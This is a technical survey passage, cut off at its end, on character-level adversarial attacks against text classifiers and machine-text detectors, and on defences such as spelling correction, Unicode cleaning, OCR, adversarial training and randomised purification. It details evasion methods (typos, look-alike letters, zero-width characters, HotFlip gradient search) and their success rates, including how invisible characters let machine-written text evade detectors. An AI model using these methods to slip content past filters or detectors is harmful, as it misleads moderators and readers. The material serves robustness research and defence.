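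Changes to a word's first or last letter are harder to defend against. Adding an "l" to the front of "awful" gives "lawful", a listed word that may well have its own code, and changing the last letter of "cold" can give "colt". The recogniser has a comparable weakness because it relies on the first and last letters being correct, and all its training typos were inside words. Training it on typos at the edges might help, but it would then lose its most reliable information about a misspelt word.

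Inserting characters other than letters does the most damage to both defences. The published coding rules do not accept "awf.ul" as a typo of any listed word, so they replace it with the hidden-word marker and the classifier loses the word. A space has a similar effect because "aw ful" counts as two words, each with its own code. With one such edit per word, an attacker can hide the strongest evidence in a review from the classifier while keeping the review readable to people.

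Without the limits, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT with the recogniser and 1.47 to fool BERT alone. The two averages cover slightly different sentences, because each system was attacked only on those it had classified correctly. Even so, they are no evidence that the recogniser made an unrestricted attack harder.

### Are the limits reasonable?

An attacker's edits must be limited in some way, because an attacker who may change anything can turn a bad review into a good one, and a classifier should then change its answer. Pruthi and colleagues chose limits meant to keep each word readable, and a small check suggests that they succeeded. Of 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 still conveyed the original sentiment to human readers, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Without these limits, an attacker could make edits that mislead people too, such as changing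 "awful" to "lawful".

But readers don't need every word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker can sacrifice a single word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. The limits also don't guarantee that a word keeps its meaning, since "cold" can become "could" without breaking any of them. For attacks on the recogniser, a sentence encoder even gave unrestricted attacks a higher similarity to the originals (0.90) than attacks under the limits (0.85), probably because the unrestricted attacks needed fewer edits. This is weaker evidence than a human study, but it doesn't support the idea that the limits are what keeps a text readable.

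The stronger, practical objection is that spammers do not have to stay within the limits. TextBugger and DeepWordBug, both older than Charmer, do not stay within them either. The 1.0% success rate is good evidence that the codes stop one inner typo per word, but the result with other characters shows that they don't stop character-level attacks in general. Jones and colleagues' method could in principle be extended to typos at the start and end of words, but more words would then share typos. Either the clusters would have to grow or the guarantee would have to weaken, and the loss of clean accuracy is already the method's main drawback.

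A defender can close some of these gaps with simple cleaning before the correction step. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) remove special characters, split words that run together, and correct misspellings up to two edits away from a dictionary word. Their splitter turns "travelagency" into "travel agency", and removing special characters should turn "awf.ul" back into "awful". But the pipeline has no step for rejoining a word the attacker has split, such as "ch rming". The fifth limit also excludes look-alike letters from other alphabets, which need a different kind of cleaning.

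### Language models as spelling correctors

A large language model should be better at working out the intended word than a small recurrent network from 2019. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) reports that adversarial typos in the questions lowered GPT-4's scores on three reasoning benchmarks by only 2.3 to 3.5 points on average. Those typos came from attacks on other models, though, so this did not test an attack aimed at GPT-4 itself. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* reports that language models repair typos internally using the wider context as well as the neighbouring fragments, which is more information than the word codes use.

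An explicit repair step has not helped much so far. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that flags words based partly on their rarity and partly on how improbable a small language model finds them, and a repair step that corrects the flagged words. The researchers tested this on four open-weight models, using mathematics problems and yes/no questions with random letter swaps. Repair did not recover a statistically significant amount of the lost accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed a modest gain. The detector's false-repair rate was 22–25%, which probably explains part of the failure.

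*ReCAST* (2026) suggests that a language model's ability to correct text is better used to train a classifier than to correct the classifier's input. Working with real Chinese text messages that contain disguised words, the study first used a large model to train a smaller one to find the disguised passages, restore them and label the message. Further training then turned the smaller model into a classifier that needs no separate restoration step. It outperformed pipelines that restored the text and then classified it. One likely reason is that a classifier placed after a corrector cannot undo the corrector's mistakes.

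*ContiGuard* (2026), a system for detecting toxic posts, reduces the same risk in another way. It uses a language model to generate an interpretation of what a disguised post may originally have meant. The detector receives both this interpretation and the post, so it still has the original evidence if the interpretation is wrong.

Real disguised messages are a good test of everyday filtering, but an attacker who searches for edits against the finished system is a different challenge. Pruthi and colleagues' finding about sensitivity is a reason for caution. A language model can return almost any word for a misspelling, so an attacker who sees the classifier's scores can look for the typo whose wrong correction helps the attack most. A corrector that restored 99% of the 434 lowercase one-edit variants of "charming" would still leave the attacker about four to try.

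## Can cleaning up Unicode remove look-alike and invisible characters?

A spelling corrector repairs visible changes, but an attacker can also change a text's stored characters without changing how it looks on the screen. Unicode, the standard for almost all text on the web, gives every character a number, written with the prefix "U+". The Latin letter "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter "а" is U+0430. Most fonts draw the two identically, but a tokenizer works from the numbers and treats them as different letters.

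Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) gave the systematic account of these edits in *Bad Characters*. They mention that developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin were already discussing invisible characters in extortion emails in 2018, and *Fall of Giants* (2021) had listed 24 such characters that an attacker could use against machine-learning systems. *Bad Characters* sorts the edits into four kinds. In each row below, the reader should see only "awful".

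| Kind of edit | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | Cyrillic "а", then "wful" |
| Invisible character | "aw", a zero-width space, "ful" |
| Reordering | a code for right-to-left display, "lufwa", a code that ends it |
| Deletion | "awx", a backspace, "ful" |

All four are character-level attacks, but edit distance doesn't reliably measure how visible they are. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, so it is 1,000 edits away from a title that looks identical.

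Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems for translation, classification and related tasks, three of them commercial. A single hidden edit per text significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three edits made most models practically useless. Content-moderation filters were also vulnerable. On a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies another, ten hidden edits worked about as well as DeepWordBug's visible typos.

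Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including a sentiment classifier, probably because their tokenizers discard such characters. Khan and P's test with invisible spaces showed that not every tokenizer does this.

Withholding the classifier's probabilities gave little protection either. In one test on the sentence-pair task, the attacker tried to force each of the three possible answers in turn. With five edits, up to 80.0% of attempts succeeded when the probabilities were visible and 79.6% when only the predicted class was visible. About a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no edits, because the target was already the right answer. This attack starts from random sets of edits and repeatedly recombines the better ones, whereas DeepWordBug ranks words.

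### Three cleaning steps

Removing hidden characters takes less guesswork than correcting spelling, because a program can apply fixed rules to the character numbers. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, used three steps:

1. Delete zero-width characters.
2. Replace look-alike letters using a table. Theirs has 47 entries, nearly all of them Cyrillic or Greek letters, each paired with the Latin letter it resembles.
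3. Apply NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that replaces variant forms of a character with the plain form.

Suppose an attacker alters three words of "The soup was cold and awful". The "s" in "soup" is now a full-width "ｓ" made for East Asian typesetting, the "c" in "cold" is Cyrillic, and "awful" now contains a zero-width space.

| Stage | "soup" | "cold" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | full-width "ｓ" + "oup" | Cyrillic "с" + "old" | "aw" + zero-width space + "ful" |
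| After step 1 | unchanged | unchanged | **awful** |
| After step 2 | unchanged | **cold** | awful |
| After step 3 | **soup** | cold | awful |

NFKC alone would have repaired only "soup". Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, explains that Unicode recognises two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers different styles of the same underlying character, such as a full-width "ｓ" and an ordinary one. NFKC merges characters of both kinds. It leaves the Cyrillic "с" unchanged because this is a separate letter, pronounced like "s", that only looks like the Latin "c". Unicode has a separate list of characters that people may confuse, but NFKC does not use it.

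NFKC can also discard information that matters. It turns 2⁵ into 25, for example, and some specialists call it "destructive" for that reason.

Direction and deletion codes need different treatment, because removing them does not restore the word. Without its direction codes, the reordered "awful" becomes "lufwa", and without the backspace, the last example becomes "awxful". Boucher and colleagues recommend putting the letters in the order a reader would see and carrying out any deletions before the text reaches the model.

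### A test on detectors of machine-written text

Shill and Nandi tested their cleaning steps on nine detectors, which are programs that classify a text as written by a person or a language model. Each detector scores a text and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Shill and Nandi set the threshold so that a detector would flag about 1% of unaltered human texts. They then attacked both human and machine-written texts, since formatting tools can also insert invisible characters into honest work.

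These are the results for three of the detectors on RAID, a large collection of human and machine-written texts:

| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | Machine texts caught, zero-width attack | Human texts flagged, zero-width attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98.5% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The attack made the RoBERTa classifier miss every machine-written text. The log-likelihood detector instead flagged almost every text as machine-written, including nearly all the human ones. That detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and long runs of the same invisible character are probably very predictable. A tester who attacked only the machine-written texts would have concluded that the attack improved this detector.

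Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters. The other 3% differed from the originals only because NFKC also changed characters that were there before the attack. After cleaning, all nine detectors caught as many machine-written texts as before the attack, and the log-likelihood detector's false-accusation rate fell from 0.985 to 0.010.

Results for look-alike letters varied more. On RAID, detection after cleaning reached 86–104% of its original level, depending on the detector. One detector caught slightly more texts after cleaning than before the attack. On a second collection, DetectRL, the range was 16–91%. Shill and Nandi attribute the lower figures to DetectRL's look-alike attack, which also swaps words, and cleaning cannot identify correctly spelt replacements.

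The swapped words are a more likely cause than gaps in the table. The table's 47 entries did reverse only 61.8% of the replaced letters on DetectRL, compared with 99.3% on RAID. But Unicode's full list of confusable characters, with 1,861 entries that map to ordinary keyboard characters, reversed 98.0% on DetectRL, and Shill and Nandi report that detection still did not recover.

The good result on RAID also depends on a table that closely matches the attack. Even so, cleaning restored only 31% of the look-alike documents exactly, mainly because RAID's attack sometimes replaces a capital "I" with a Cyrillic letter that is missing from the table. An attacker who knew the table could use only characters missing from it. The full list would cover most of these characters, but it altered 15% of unattacked RAID documents, compared with 3% for the short table. It also increased false accusations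 on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. One problem is that it can turn a look-alike of capital "I" into a lower-case "l".

### Cleaning the training data as well

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested cleaning the training data in the same way as the input, so that the detector would learn from the kind of text it later receives. The detector was built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and its training data included RAID texts in both original and attacked versions. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught on RAID's hidden test set, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts.

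| Training data | Input not cleaned | Input cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 93.8% | **96.6%** |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Cleaning only the input gave the best result. When the training data was cleaned too, many attacked texts became identical to their originals, and the researchers' software discarded them as duplicates. A sample of 1,892 RAID texts shrank to 1,223 distinct ones. The detector therefore trained on fewer texts, none of which contained these attacks.

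The difference between 96.6% and 94.5% is weak evidence by itself, because each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds varied by 10.7 points. However, a second version of the detector, with added measures of writing style, showed the same pattern with a larger gap (94.7% against 87.5%).

The evidence against cleaning only the training data is much stronger. A detector trained that way caught 11.1% of texts with look-alike letters and 1.1% of those with zero-width characters. A detector whose training data kept its attacked examples caught 85.8% and 73.8%, and cleaning its input raised both figures to 97.0%, the same as for unattacked text.

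Input cleaning also did almost no harm to detection on ordinary English. On two other collections, which contained no Unicode attacks, two of the main detection measures were the same to four decimal places with and without it.

### What survives the cleaning

Typos such as "awfxl" and "awf.ul" pass through all three steps because they contain only normal keyboard characters. Cleaning Unicode therefore does little against the attacks in the earlier sections and must be combined with another defence.

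The three steps don't remove added spaces either. One of RAID's attacks puts extra spaces between words. After cleaning, the Shill and Nandi detectors still caught only 0–92% as many machine-written texts as before the attack. A fourth step, which replaces each run of spaces with a single space, raised this to 90–100%, but it cannot rejoin a split word such as "aw ful".

In other languages, a look-alike letter may be the correct one. Shill and Nandi's table would turn the first two letters of the Russian word "сок" ("juice") into Latin "c" and "o" but leave the "к", which has no entry in the table, in Cyrillic. The result is a word in two alphabets, like one an attacker might produce. A defender could apply the table only to words that already mix alphabets, but neither 2026 study tested this.

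Other cleaning steps can damage honest text as well:

- The pipeline that Mady and colleagues used removes accents, which would turn the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already).
- Deleting zero-width characters breaks up many emoji, because, as Di Cristofaro shows, a zero-width joiner holds their parts together.
- Persian uses a zero-width character in its normal spelling.

Both 2026 studies used only English text, so they do not show how much these changes would harm a classifier that handles several languages.

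### Reading the text as an image

A defender can avoid lists and tables by turning the text into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR), the software that extracts text from scanned pages. OCR works from what a person would see, so invisible characters have no effect, and a Cyrillic "а" usually comes out as a Latin "a". The classifier does not need retraining.

Boucher and colleagues tested this OCR defence on an English–French translation model, with 500 attacked sentences for each kind of edit. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation quality score on unattacked sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread normal text.

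But these texts were created earlier, against the undefended model, and then replayed. That matters mainly for edits that leave a visible mark, because an attacker can look for marks that the OCR program misreads. Invisible characters disappear from the image whatever the attacker does.

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, ran such an attack by adding accents and similar marks to letters. They placed a newer OCR program, TrOCR, in front of a classifier of Wikipedia comments and searched for marks that caused errors in the combined system. Up to five marks per text cut the classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 31.8%. People could still understand the altered sentences. Of 200 participants, at least 93% correctly judged whether a sentence was abusive for eleven of the twelve sentences, and 80% did so for the other. The test sentences were short and hand-picked, so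 longer texts might be harder to read.

Removing accents before the OCR step should undo this attack in English, where few words need them. In French or Vietnamese, doing so would also remove marks that distinguish one word from another.

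## Does training on character edits, or reading raw characters, make a classifier robust?

Spelling correctors and Unicode cleaning change the text before the classifier reads it. A defender can instead change the classifier, either by training it on texts with character edits or by having it read single characters rather than tokens. Training on edited texts gives partial protection, but reading characters gave almost none in the best-known early test.

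### Training on the worst edit

In ordinary training, a program feeds the network a text and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment:

1. Attack the network in its current state, and keep the permitted edit that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the edited text correctly.

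In symbols, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over training texts *S* with labels *y*, of

max *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*′), *y*),

where *L* is the loss and the maximum covers every text *S*′ within edit distance *k* of *S*.

Suppose the training text is "The soup was cold and awful". The search might find that changing "awful" to "awf.ul" harms the network's prediction most, and the network is then trained to label that version negative. On the next pass, "awf.ul" may no longer work, so the search picks another edit, perhaps "col d". The training examples therefore keep changing to target the network's remaining weaknesses.

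Noise augmentation adds random typos to the training data instead of searching for damaging ones. This takes almost no extra computation, but most random typos are harmless. A typo in "was", for example, leaves "cold" and "awful" intact, so the network learns little about its weak points from it. The *Adv-BERT* tests, in which random typos did far less damage than well-placed ones, support this.

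A third option is to attack the classifier once, store the altered texts and train on them, but Si and colleagues found that classifiers trained this way did poorly under a new attack.

### One-edit training on SST-2

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested adversarial training on BERT in 2024, using the film-review sentences of SST-2. They trained five classifiers on Charmer's edits, limited to one character per text, and five on TextGrad's word substitutions, each from a different random initialisation. They used TRADES, a method that trains the network to label the original text correctly and to give the edited text a similar output.

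They then attacked the trained classifiers with one-edit Charmer and with TextFooler. The ± figures show the spread across the five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success rate, one character edit | Success rate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| On Charmer's edits | 87.2% ± 1.3 | **20.3%** ± 1.2 | 95.2% ± 1.2 |
| On TextGrad's substitutions | 80.9% ± 0.6 | 67.3% ± 4.9 | **71.4%** ± 3.6 |

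Training on character edits cut the success rate of a single edit by more than two thirds. The classifier gets about 69 of 100 sentences right under attack, compared with 33 after ordinary training. When nobody attacks, it gets about five fewer right than it would after ordinary training. By these figures, training on edits reduces errors overall if attackers write more than about one text in eight.

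The classifier is also much more robust to a single unrestricted edit than BERT with the word recogniser from Pruthi and colleagues. Charmer fooled that system on every sentence with an average of 1.28 edits, so at least 72% of the sentences must have needed only one edit.

But the test allowed the attacker only one edit, the same number as in training. An attacker allowed ten edits, Charmer's usual limit on SST-2, would fool the trained classifier at least as often, so its success rate would be at least 20.3%.

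### Does protection carry over between typos and synonyms?

TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, had the same success rate to one decimal place with and without training on typos. This makes sense, since a network can learn to handle the fragments that "awfxl" is split into without changing how it weighs "terrible" against "awful".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training on word substitutions makes a classifier more vulnerable to character edits, but the increase of 3.3 points is smaller than the spread of 4.9 points between runs. Their figures for ordinary training also match those of the publicly available BERT classifier from their main tests, so the baseline seems to be that single model, trained with its own recipe. The data support the weaker claim that training on word substitutions doesn't help against character edits.

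Training on word substitutions left fewer sentences correctly classified under a one-edit attack, about 26 in 100 compared with 33, mainly because accuracy on clean texts fell by more than 11 points. During this training, accuracy on clean texts and on texts with a character edit rose for about 400 steps and then began to decline, while accuracy against TextFooler kept improving.

The researchers suggest that robustness to character edits conflicts less with clean accuracy than robustness to word substitutions does. That may be true, but the two kinds of training were not equally demanding, because Charmer changed one character per text while TextGrad, at its recommended settings, could replace whole words. A fairer comparison would match the attacks by how much they damage an undefended classifier.

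An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of attack. *destroR* offers some support for this, since training Bangla sentiment classifiers on several attack families together lowered the success rate of every attack. However, those attacks replaced words or rewrote whole sentences, and none used character edits.

### Do classifiers cope with new kinds of character edit?

Character edits also vary widely. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, collected ten kinds that leave text mostly readable to people. They include shuffling the inner letters of a word, removing its vowels ("hrmlss" for "harmless"), cutting off its last letter, joining it to the next word, inserting symbols ("h}ar}m}less"), and replacing letters with similar-looking ones. Eger and Benz applied these edits to the input of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more training.

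A program randomly edited words at a set rate of 20%, 50% or 80% without querying the model, so this tested robustness to noise rather than to an attacker who searches for edits that fool the model. Even so, look-alike letters at the 20% rate lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by more than 40 points (taking its clean accuracy as 100) when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At the 80% rate, it did worse than guessing. Misspellings that keep a word's pronunciation did the least harm, lowering accuracy by at most 10 points on any task.

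Eger and Benz then trained RoBERTa on edited texts in two ways. In the first, the training and test texts had the same kind of edit. In the second, the training texts had every kind except the one in the test. The second is closer to a real defender's position, because defenders don't know in advance which edits an attacker will use.

When the training edits matched the attack, training helped most at high edit rates. In part-of-speech tagging, the largest gain was 40 points, for shuffled inner letters. Eger and Benz call these results an unrealistic upper bound, because the defender would have to know the attack in advance. They conclude overall that such training restores performance only to a limited degree under realistic conditions.

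Unicode tests by Mady and colleagues also suggest that a classifier trained on one kind of odd spelling may be no better prepared for another. Their detector missed most texts with look-alike letters when cleaning had removed such examples from its training data.

Noise augmentation is particularly prone to this weakness because someone has to think of each kind of noise. Charmer's search can insert, delete or replace any character in its alphabet, so training on the edits it finds covers many kinds at once. That training would still miss look-alike letters and invisible characters if the alphabet leaves them out.

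### Random and searched edits compared on CLIP

In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how much the search adds to random edits. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into embeddings in a shared space, so that a caption lands near a matching picture. CLIP can sort news items by topic without training on news. A tester picks one picture for each topic, and CLIP assigns each item to the topic whose picture has the embedding closest to the item's.

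Their training method, LEAF, needs no labels. It searches for a one-character edit that changes a caption's embedding a lot, then trains the text encoder to give the edited caption the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unedited one. Since clean captions should keep roughly their old embeddings, other programs that rely on CLIP, such as image generators, can use the new encoder without retraining. The researchers trained on 80,000 captions and went through them 30 times.

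Training the encoder on character edits raised its AG News accuracy under a one-edit Charmer attack from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Two larger CLIP models gained 13 to 16 points under attack. The trained encoder also did better than the original against attacks of two to five edits, although it had trained only on single edits.

The gains were similar on film reviews, but from a much lower starting point. Accuracy under attack rose from 6.8% to 23.2% on SST-2 and from 13.7% to 31.0% on IMDB, in a comparison that also replaced the image encoder. Random guessing would score about 50% on either dataset.

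LEAF's search normally tries 50 random positions and then 50 random characters. If it tries only one of each, the edit is random and the method becomes plain noise augmentation. The table shows accuracy on AG News under the one-edit attack.

| Positions and characters tried in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No training on edits | 44.5% |
| 1 (random typos) | 54.4% |
| 5 | 58.6% |
| 20 | 60.7% |
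| 50 | **63.2%** |

Training on random typos gave about half of the total gain against an attacker with a single edit, even though it requires no search. A more thorough search than LEAF's added little. On a smaller CLIP model, accuracy under attack was 60.2% after training with full Charmer and 59.8% after training with LEAF. At the speeds measured on that model, searching over 30 passes through the captions would take about 26 days with Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF.

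The researchers also had to stop the search from changing the meaning of captions. A single edit can turn "bear" into "beer" or "stop" into "shop", and the encoder should not learn to treat such pairs alike. They therefore rejected edits that created a new English word. Without this rule, accuracy under attack was higher, at 66.3%, but CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 74.7% before any training on edits to 65.5%, as the embeddings of different object names moved closer together. With the rule, recognition accuracy fell only to 72.6%.

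Jones and colleagues faced this trade-off when they merged words into shared codes. On AG News, clean accuracy stayed at about 78% either way, so the damage didn't show. Sorting news into four broad topics probably doesn't require a model to distinguish between similar words, so a defender who checks clean accuracy only on an easy task could miss the damage.

The study did not test word substitutions, so it doesn't show whether the SST-2 result on transfer also holds for CLIP.

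### Why character models are still vulnerable

A model that reads one character at a time doesn't group letters into larger tokens that a typo could break up. Changing "awful" to "awfxl" alters only one of the five letters it receives, so the model might seem much harder to fool.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that reading characters did not make one model of the time robust. The model built a vector for each word from its letters, then used the sequence of vectors to classify AG News items. It labelled an item about South Africa's Soweto township "World" with 57% confidence. When the attacker changed "mood" to "mooP", it labelled the item "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

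The model still has to work out what a word means from its spelling, and words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. Since "cold" and "gold" differ by one letter, the model must react strongly to some one-letter changes. It also computes a vector for any string at all, including strings that are not words, and that vector may land near the wrong word. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the closest words to several misspellings and picked out cases where the original was not among the top five:

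| Original | Misspelling | Closest words according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, coral, morals |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress |

Only the last misspelling keeps roughly the right meaning. A word-based model would have lost "loral", while the character model may treat it as "moral". Pruthi and colleagues found the same problem with spelling correctors, where a wrong word can help the attacker more than a missing one.

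### How HotFlip finds its edits

A character model also makes the attacker's search cheaper, provided that the attacker has the model's weights (a white-box attack). HotFlip represents each position in the text as a row of switches, one for each character of the alphabet, with only the current character switched on. A single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives a slope for every switch, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that switch were turned up. The estimated effect of replacing character *a* with *b* is

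(slope for *b*) − (slope for *a*).

Suppose the slope at the last letter of "mood" is −0.2 for "d" and 1.1 for "P". Replacing "d" with "P" is then estimated to raise the loss by 1.1 − (−0.2) = 1.3. One pass gives this estimate for every possible replacement in the text, whereas a score-based attacker would have to query the classifier about each one. The estimate can be wrong because a slope describes tiny changes, and replacing a letter is a large one. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising combinations of edits as it searches. The method doesn't work directly on BERT, because the tokenizer converts the characters into tokens before they reach the network.

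By changing up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the model choose a wrong class with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. To get a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average, or about ten in a 240-character news item. The changes hardly affected people's accuracy. In a test with 600 items, half of them altered, the annotators' median accuracy was 87.5% on the clean items and 85.7% on the altered ones.

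### Training a character model on edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training and compared this with training methods that need less computation. In the table, "embedding noise" means small harmful changes to the numbers that represent each character. These changes don't correspond to any actual typo.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success rate of HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
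| Ordinary | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Random character changes | 91.4% | 95.6% |
| Embedding noise | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| HotFlip's edits | **92.4%** | **69.3%** |

Training on random character changes barely helped against HotFlip, although it gave half of the gain for CLIP. The size of the attack may explain much of the difference. The attacker could make only one edit against CLIP, while HotFlip could change a tenth of the text and had many chances to find a weakness that random training had missed. The models and measures also differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

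Training on HotFlip's edits worked much better and even raised clean accuracy slightly, whereas BERT's fell by five points on SST-2. Still, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of texts. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training attack made all its changes at once after a single backward pass, while the test attack searched step by step. Both attacks only replaced characters, so the 69.3% does not cover insertions or deletions.

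### Byte-level models, and what a test of them needs

Many newer models without a tokenizer read bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. The usual encoding, UTF-8, stores a plain Latin letter as one byte and most other characters as two or more. A Latin "a" is the byte 97, while the Cyrillic "а" that looks the same is the two bytes 208 and 176. A zero-width space takes three bytes. A byte-level classifier therefore still receives look-alike and invisible characters, and it needs the Unicode cleaning or some training on texts that contain them.

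Modern byte-level models are larger than the 2017 network and were trained on far more text, including many accidental typos, so HotFlip's success rates may not apply to them. But they still have to tell "cold" from "gold" by a single byte, so the underlying difficulty remains.

Such models are often tested on randomly misspelled input, but a model that does well on this test can still be vulnerable to attack. If a model misclassifies only 0.1% of the 4,483 one-edit variants of "The soup was cold and awful", a random typo will almost never fool it, but an attacker who searches the variants can find four or five that work. Ebrahimi and colleagues also cite a 2018 finding by Belinkov and Bisk that character-level translation systems were overly sensitive even to random keyboard slips.

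To support a claim of robustness, a tester would have to run a new attack search, such as Charmer, on the byte-level model itself and allow more than one edit. If the weights are public, the test should also include a gradient-based search such as HotFlip, because without a tokenizer an attacker can compute a gradient for every byte.

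## How does randomised purification work?

Randomised purification changes the input text, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier. It makes several copies of the text and randomly removes parts of each. A language model fills in the missing parts, the classifier labels every copy, and a vote decides the final class. Attackers usually tune their edits to one exact text, so the edits may stop working in copies that differ from it.

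### From noisy images to masked text

Researchers first used purification on images. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to see. The defender adds random noise to drown out those changes, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. That model has learned what ordinary images look like, so its output should resemble the original picture. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, write the first step as

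*x*′ = *x* + ε,

where *x* is the image as received and ε contains a random number for every pixel, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The model then removes the noise, usually over many rounds.

Image purification works because brightness is a scale, so changing a pixel from 120 to 123 makes it slightly lighter. But the numbers a tokenizer assigns to words are only labels, so adding 3 to the number for "soup" could produce any word. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) gives this as the reason image methods do not carry over directly to text.

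The usual substitute for noise is masking, which replaces random words with the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. A masked language model can then replace the generative model and predict the hidden words. Masking is less thorough than Gaussian noise, which alters every pixel, including those the attacker changed. It removes some words completely but leaves the others as they were, including any typos.

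### Random changes and a vote

An early version, described by Swenor and Kalita (2022) in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, changes random words directly instead of masking them and having a model refill them. It splits a review into sentences and makes seven copies of each. In each copy, it picks a random word five times, and each time it runs a spelling checker on the word, replaces it with a synonym from WordNet, or deletes it. The classifier labels every copy, and the majority label becomes the label for the whole review. A ten-sentence review therefore needs 70 classifications.

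Their second version draws 41 sentences at random, with repeats, and makes one change in each. It ran about four times as fast.

Swenor and Kalita argue that their defence overcomes an attack because it is more likely to change words than the attacker is. This is unconvincing because they assume that the attacker picks words at random, while DeepWordBug picks the most important ones. Their formula for the defence also does not give a probability, since its value exceeds one million for a review of ten 20-word sentences.

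The random changes rarely affect a given typo. Five random picks from a 20-word sentence include a particular word about 23% of the time, and one pick includes it 5% of the time. Splitting the review into sentences may matter more. If the attacker puts typos in three of ten sentences, the other seven still have 49 of the 70 votes.

### Voting on samples of the text

Sample Shielding, the defence in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, draws 100 random samples from the text, each with 30% of the words, without trying to repair them. The classifier labels each sample, and a majority vote decides the final label. A sample of "The soup was cold and awful" has two words, such as "soup awful" or "was cold".

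The method relies on attackers changing only a few words, because they want to preserve the meaning. A sample with 30% of the words leaves out any given typo 70% of the time. The designers' tests support this reasoning. On texts attacked in advance, accuracy fell as the samples grew, with large drops once they contained at least 60% of the words.

The designers also tried other ways to sample and vote:

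- Sampling whole sentences suited BERT on long reviews but worked badly on AG News, where an item has too few sentences.
- A window of consecutive words, moved along the text, typically gave accuracy 10 to 20 points lower than random samples.
- A small neural network that combined the scores mostly did no better than a majority vote, unless its training data included attacked texts.

Sample Shielding needs no retraining, but the classifier has to classify fragments unlike its training data. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this problem by training the classifier on masked text. RanMASK replaces each hidden word with a mask, so the remaining words keep their positions. The classifier then labels many masked copies of the text, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

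Gietz and Kalita point out that the defender must train a new classifier for each dataset and each masking rate, which is a drawback, but this allows a very high masking rate. They quote an accuracy of 91.1% on AG News with 90% of the words hidden. A news item usually contains many words that reveal its topic, so a few of them are often enough. A short film review may depend on a single word, such as "awful", and masking that word removes most of the evidence.

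### Filling the gaps with a language model

Li, Song and Qiu added the refilling step. Their method makes ten copies of a text, replaces random words in each with masks, and inserts extra masks between words. BERT then fills all the masks. An inserted mask can add a word, as when "in the city" becomes "in the big city" in one of their examples. The classifier computes class probabilities for each refilled copy, and the method averages them.

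Image purification usually improves one picture over many rounds. Because this is slow, Li, Song and Qiu replaced it with ten separate repairs of one round each.

The same BERT network fills in the masked words and classifies the text. During training, it learns to classify both the original text and a masked version, and to restore the hidden words. The main version of the method also includes adversarial training with embedding noise, similar to that in the HotFlip comparison. The classifier therefore differs from an ordinary BERT even before purification begins, and some of the protection may come from this training.

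This method was designed for word substitutions, and its designers tested it only on them. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) mistakenly lists DeepWordBug among the attacks in those tests.

### MaskPure step by step

MaskPure, by Gietz and Kalita, uses one BERT model as the classifier and another as the refiller. They leave the ready-made classifier unchanged but train the refiller further on texts from the same dataset, so it should fill the gaps in a news item with words that are common in news.

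For a text of *j* words, the algorithm is:

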